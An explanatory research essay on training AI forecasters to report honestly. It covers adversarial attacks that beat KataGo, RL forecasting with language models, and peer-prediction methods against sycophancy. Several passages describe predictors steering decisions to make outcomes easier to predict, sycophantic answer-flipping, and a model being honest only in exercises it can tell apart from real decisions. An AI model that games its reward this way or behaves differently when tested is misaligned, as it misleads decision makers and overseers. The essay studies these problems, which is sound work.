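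Nearly all these attackers captured a ring of stones. The exception, which won 91 percent of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a win rate of 27 percent instead of 65 against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 65,536. But no defence worked reliably against new versions of the attacks it was trained on, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to counter.

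The May 2024 network seems to be the newest one tested in a published study, so it is unclear whether current versions of KataGo still have the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so both copies can keep sharing a mistake. If KataGo estimates that the player with the ring has a 99 percent chance of winning, a copy playing the other side estimates that the attack has a 1 percent chance and has no reason to try it. The games then contain almost no evidence that the attack works.

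### What carries over to predictors

Predictors should be much less prone to cycling than programs that play rock-paper-scissors or poker. In those games, a strategy with no randomness loses to an opponent who knows it, so equilibrium play has to be random. An honest predictor, by contrast, has an expected score of at least zero even against a rival that has access to its reports in advance.

The theorem about pure equilibria also applies to a simplified predictor game. Suppose there are two actions, whose true chances of a good outcome are again 50 and 25 percent, and every report must be a whole percentage. Each predictor then has 10,201 possible pairs of reports. Under a soft decision rule and the Brier score, honesty is again the only equilibrium, and it is pure. The methods that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study would therefore reach honesty from any starting point that gives every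 pair some probability, and the latest strategy would converge, not just the average. Under a hard rule with the optimistic rule for disagreements, the predictors would learn to report the true chance for action 1 but could keep any harmless mixture of reports about action 2.

At every step, these methods compare the expected scores of all 10,201 pairs, including pairs that would have changed the decision, which a network following its gradient cannot do. This comparison lets them leave the stuck point where both predictors underrate action 1, but it requires the true probabilities for action 1 even when the decision maker may never be choosing it.

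Predictors mostly do not have the problem that a moving reference would solve. A fixed reference would also distort their reports, as in the earlier example where a penalty centred on 50 percent lowered the best report of a 90 percent chance to 70. Resetting the reference to each new report would give 80, then 85, then 87.5 percent, approaching the true 90. But an untaken action produces no outcomes to move the report towards the truth, so the report would stay at the reference.

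The Go results are more worrying, because Go does not need randomised play either. Both players see the whole board, so a fixed strategy can be optimal. Difficulty in learning to randomise therefore cannot explain KataGo's failure, and a predictor game with a pure equilibrium could fail in the same way.

Part of KataGo's network is also a predictor in the ordinary sense. It estimates the chance of winning, trains on the results of self-play games, and helps choose the moves. Its estimates are accurate in the positions that self-play usually reaches but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Two copies that both underrate a winning attack are like two predictors that both underrate a good action.

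This is a reason to be cautious about training a predictor against an exact copy. The copy shares every error, so the two never disagree about an untaken action. A separately trained rival might disagree, but Go programs with different designs have the same weakness, which suggests that separate training does not guarantee different errors.

Adding a tiny share of special positions to the training of KataGo, a Go program, protected it from a known attack. This suggests that occasionally testing untaken actions can correct predictors' reports in the cases tested. But slight variations of the attack got past the defence. If predictors generalise in the same way, testing an action on some patients may leave the reports for somewhat different patients uncorrected.

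The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a Go opponent can steer the game towards KataGo's worst positions, while there may be no one looking for a predictor's mistakes. But even without an attacker, a false report does harm if it stops someone from taking a good action.

The attack on KataGo suggests that developers could test a predictor by freezing it and training a new rival to beat it. The best rival would gain 0.223 in expected log score against a predictor at the stuck point and nothing against an honest one, so the test can distinguish two states that look the same in the training scores. As before, the rival would have to try reports far from the current ones.

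Such a test would be harder to run than one in Go, because it needs real or accurately simulated outcomes for untaken actions. In Go, an attacker can play millions of simulated games at no risk. Even in simulation, finding errors can take a lot of computation. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A predictor can also pass the test without being honest, because rivals gain nothing from its harmless errors about action 2.

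## What language model training adds

The predictors so far have been single numbers or small networks. A practical forecasting system would more likely be a language model, which reasons in text and then writes a probability. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

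No published experiment seems to have trained language models on the zero-sum predictor game. Hudson tested it only on small networks in a toy environment. The closest evidence comes from language models that learned to forecast real events, to play other zero-sum games against themselves, or to answer questions in games designed to reward honesty.

### Forecasting real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and showed the model only news headlines from before that date. The reward was the Brier penalty with its sign reversed. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeating questions with known outcomes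 led to severe overfitting. All 1,265 test questions came from after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50 percent would give a penalty of 0.25. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. The trained model in the table also learned from 100,000 synthetic questions. Newer models still trail the markets. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays resolved questions to 12 models. Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12, but none of them matched the market forecasts of the time.

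Turtel and colleagues also found that a common training method can undo a proper score's incentive for honest forecasts. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several forecasts for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A model trained this way put 39.3 percent of its forecasts within ten points of 0 or 100 percent, compared with 7.9 percent when the division was left out.

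The division can cause this in a group of two forecasts, for example. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance, and the forecasts are 60 and 80 percent. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast wins by 0.12 if the event occurs and loses by 0.28 if it does not, for an average loss of 0.04. After the division, wins and losses count equally, and the higher forecast wins 60 percent of the time. Training therefore pushes the forecasts up, away from the true probability. For any event that is more likely than not, it keeps pushing them towards 100 percent.

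Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

The choice of proper score matters too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five strictly proper scores as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120b, with the same data, optimiser and number of training steps. The scores produced forecasters with different strengths, and most of these forecasters did better than the untrained model.

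### When subtracting the other samples' scores removes steering

Policy-gradient methods often reduce noise by subtracting the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies this leave-one-out baseline to language models. With n samples and rewards R₁ to Rₙ, sample i is left with

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

The zero-sum score has the same formula. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including sample i, which only multiplies Aᵢ by (n − 1)/n. Developers might therefore seem to be training language models on the zero-sum score already.

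In most training, however, each sample meets its own copy of the world. If the model writes eight reports, eight separate decision makers read one report each, and each takes its own action. The baseline then has no effect on the incentive to steer. To see why, let π(yᵢ) be the probability that the model writes report yᵢ. Training moves the model in the direction ∇ log π(yᵢ), which makes that report more likely, in proportion to Aᵢ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the standard proof that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged:

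1. The samples are independent, so the average of Rⱼ · ∇ log π(yᵢ) equals the average of Rⱼ times the average of ∇ log π(yᵢ).
2. The average of ∇ log π(yᵢ) is zero, because the probabilities of all possible reports add up to one and cannot all rise together.
3. The subtracted terms therefore average zero, and only the ordinary reward Rᵢ determines where training goes.

The proof fails if all the reports are used to make one decision. One report can then change the action and therefore the other reports' scores, so Rⱼ is no longer independent of yᵢ. The subtraction now removes whatever a report gains by changing the shared action to one that is easier to predict.

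In the two-action example, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. One sample gives both probabilities correctly, and the other gives 0.2 for action 1 instead of 0.5. The decision maker uses a hard rule, and also uses the optimistic rule if it has both reports.

| Set-up | Honest report's average log score | False report's average log score | False report's advantage |
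|---|---|---|---|
| Each report gets its own decision | −0.693 | −0.562 | +0.131 |
| Both reports feed one decision | −0.693 | −0.916 | −0.223 |

The same subtraction makes the false report more common in the first set-up and rarer in the second. To get exactly the zero-sum score, the developer must also score every report against the same outcome. Drawing a separate outcome of the same action for each report would give the same average difference with more noise.

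*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) describes another training method in which one sample's reward depends on the other samples. It corrects the baseline to make it independent again. That correction is right for that method, but in the predictor game it would restore the incentive to steer.

In a simulation, the shared set-up needs only one decision and one outcome per group, instead of one of each per report. A real decision has only one outcome anyway, so a developer who passes every sample's conditional predictions to the decision maker and subtracts the group average is already using the zero-sum score. In one of Turtel and colleagues' methods, the developer instead subtracts a learned baseline, which is a network's estimate of the reward. That estimate does not change with the action taken, so any reward for steering remains.

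GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also have to be removed. In the shared set-up, the honest report beats the false one if the outcome is good and loses if it is bad, and each outcome happens half the time. The division makes wins and losses count equally, which removes the honest report's advantage.

Sampling can also move training off the stuck point, as random variation in the reports did earlier. A language model writes its probability as text, so its report can vary from one sample to the next. Suppose the model normally reports 0.2 for action 1 but reports the true 0.5 once in 1,000 samples. About 6 percent of groups of 64 samples then contain at least one true report. In a shared decision under the optimistic rule, that report changes the action and outscores the others on average, so training makes it more common.

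Samples from one model normally have the same knowledge, but search tools could give them different information. If only one sample finds a decisive article about action 2, that sample gains when the decision maker takes action 2.

### Self-play with language models

Training a single language model on both sides of a zero-sum game can work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPIRAL* with tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. After 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning and knowledge tests had risen from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although the training included no material from those tests.

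With plain policy-gradient training, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model answered with little more than a move such as "bet". Its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. Liu and colleagues prevented this by keeping a separate running average of the rewards for each side of each game and subtracting it from those rewards. The reasoning then stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the test average rose from 40 to 47 percent.

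The separate averages matter because the two sides of a game can have unequal chances. If the first player wins 60 percent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. Without separate averages, much of each update reflects which side the model played instead of how well it played. These effects cancel over enough games, so using separate averages, like any baseline of this kind, leaves the average update unchanged. The collapse was therefore caused by noise, and it can happen even in a game with the right incentives.

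Competing predictors have identical roles, which removes this source of noise, but their outcomes are still noisy. In the shared decision above, the honest report either wins by 0.916 or loses by 0.470 each time, and its average gain is only 0.223.

The model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50 and 53 percent, which cannot show how close it was to an equilibrium. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the model's win rate against that opponent from zero to 62.5 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting the opponent's habits. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. A predictor trained against a frozen rival could similarly learn to steer towards whatever that rival predicts badly.

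A language model might also approach an equilibrium by reasoning about its opponents, without further training. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves this for many repeated games, if the agents learn from past play what their opponents do and eventually respond almost optimally. The result covers only situations that arise in play, so it does not extend to actions the agents never take.

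### Games designed to reward honesty

Peer prediction rewards honest answers by comparing what several respondents say, without using the correct answers. Theorems show that honesty is an equilibrium in peer prediction, as it is in the predictor game. Researchers have now trained language models on peer prediction games.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer for helping a small "expert" model predict the other respondents' answers. They made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers.

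The pairs were fixed before this second round of training, so the respondents did not adapt to one another as they learned. The experiment therefore shows that the score favours truthful answers, but it does not test whether competing learners reach the honest equilibrium. The theorems also do not cover collusion.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove last-iterate convergence to a truthful equilibrium in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. In their game, several language models judge whether an answer is correct, and each gets a higher reward when its judgments carry information about the others' judgments. The proof assumes that the models stay near truthful behaviour and that the rewards have suitable curvature there, so, like the local results for predictors, it does not cover models that start far from honesty. The experiments adjusted the models' answer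 probabilities for ten rounds without changing their weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models' majority judgment was 70.7 percent accurate, compared with 60.0 percent for the best alternative.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) is the closest case to the predictor game. The paper aims to stop a model from changing its answers to agree with the user. For each true-or-false question, the model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The reward, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, has two parts. One rewards answers that are more common among the 64 responses than those responses predicted, and the other rewards accurate predictions. The 64 rewards always add up to zero.

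For example, if 70 percent answer "true" and the typical prediction was 50 percent, the first part of the score is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for "true" and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for "false". The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that flipped when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The effect was less consistent in four other models.

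The researchers prove that honest answers earn more than sycophantic ones in large groups, but they do not prove that training makes the model honest. They also tried related scoring methods, and the strength of the theoretical guarantee did not predict the result:

| Scoring method | When honesty is an equilibrium | Change in flipped answers | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
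| Bayesian Truth Serum | In very large groups | −19 points | +13 points |
| Robust version | In any group of three or more | +11 points | −13 points |
| Robust version with a fixed total reward | In any group of three or more | No change | −5 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | Only under extra conditions on beliefs | −15 points | +14 points |

Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the successful methods worked because they reward rarer answers more, so a minority of honest answers can outscore a majority of sycophantic ones in the same group. They also note that the robust versions compare each response with only two others, which makes their rewards noisier and might explain the failures. Each result comes from a single training run and 100 test questions.

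Two of the runs collapsed. In one, the reward left out the part for accurate predictions, and the model began giving the same answer to every question. Its accuracy fell to about 50 percent. In the other, a different model collapsed under the full reward. Once all 64 responses agree, they earn equal rewards, so training has nothing to reinforce and the model stops changing.

Training language models with policy gradients on the zero-sum score would carry the same danger, because identical samples, like exact copies, always score zero against one another.

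In the Bayesian Truth Serum, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns as much as an honest group, and only the starting point favours honesty. Competing predictors don't have this problem for predictions about actions that the decision maker takes, because those predictions are checked against real outcomes.

### From past questions to present decisions

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions that had already resolved, so nothing it wrote could change the answers. On such questions, a predictor that always reports the truth gives the same forecasts as one that would shade its reports whenever that made the outcome easier to predict. Both earn the same rewards, so training neither rewards nor punishes steering. Adding a rival doesn't change this, because the rival can't affect the outcome either.

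The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system that trains a model to forecast events that have not yet happened and rewards it once they resolve. Training on these open questions is like training on historical ones unless people act on the forecasts, in which case it can begin to reward the model for influencing the outcomes.

Hudson doubts that training only on data that predictions cannot affect will produce the right behaviour when predictions can affect the outcome, and has suggested mixing simple decision problems into the training. Human decisions would probably be too expensive, but simple AI systems could make the decisions, and older language models could write large numbers of problems. In these problems, a false report could change the action, and the zero-sum score would penalise the false report.

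As with the simulated decisions described earlier, the model might learn to be honest only in problems of this kind. Hudson considers this a somewhat unnatural way to generalise but does not rule it out. A model that is honest in the simple problems and steers everywhere else would earn the same training reward as one that is honest everywhere. A language model may be able to distinguish an exercise from a real decision by the wording of the prompt alone.

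Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison with other methods shows that what a model learns under one prompt may not carry over to another. One method, which adjusts only 32 of the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between words), cut flipped answers from 24 to 3 percent under the prompt used in training. When a different prompt also asked for a prediction, accuracy fell by 12 points with the user's opinion present and by 15 points without it. Training with the Bayesian Truth Serum reduced flipped answers under both prompts, so improvements can carry over. But going from simple exercises to decisions with real consequences is a much larger change than a new prompt. A developer could test for this problem by training on one family of decision problems and measuring steering in another, with unfamiliar decision makers and higher stakes.
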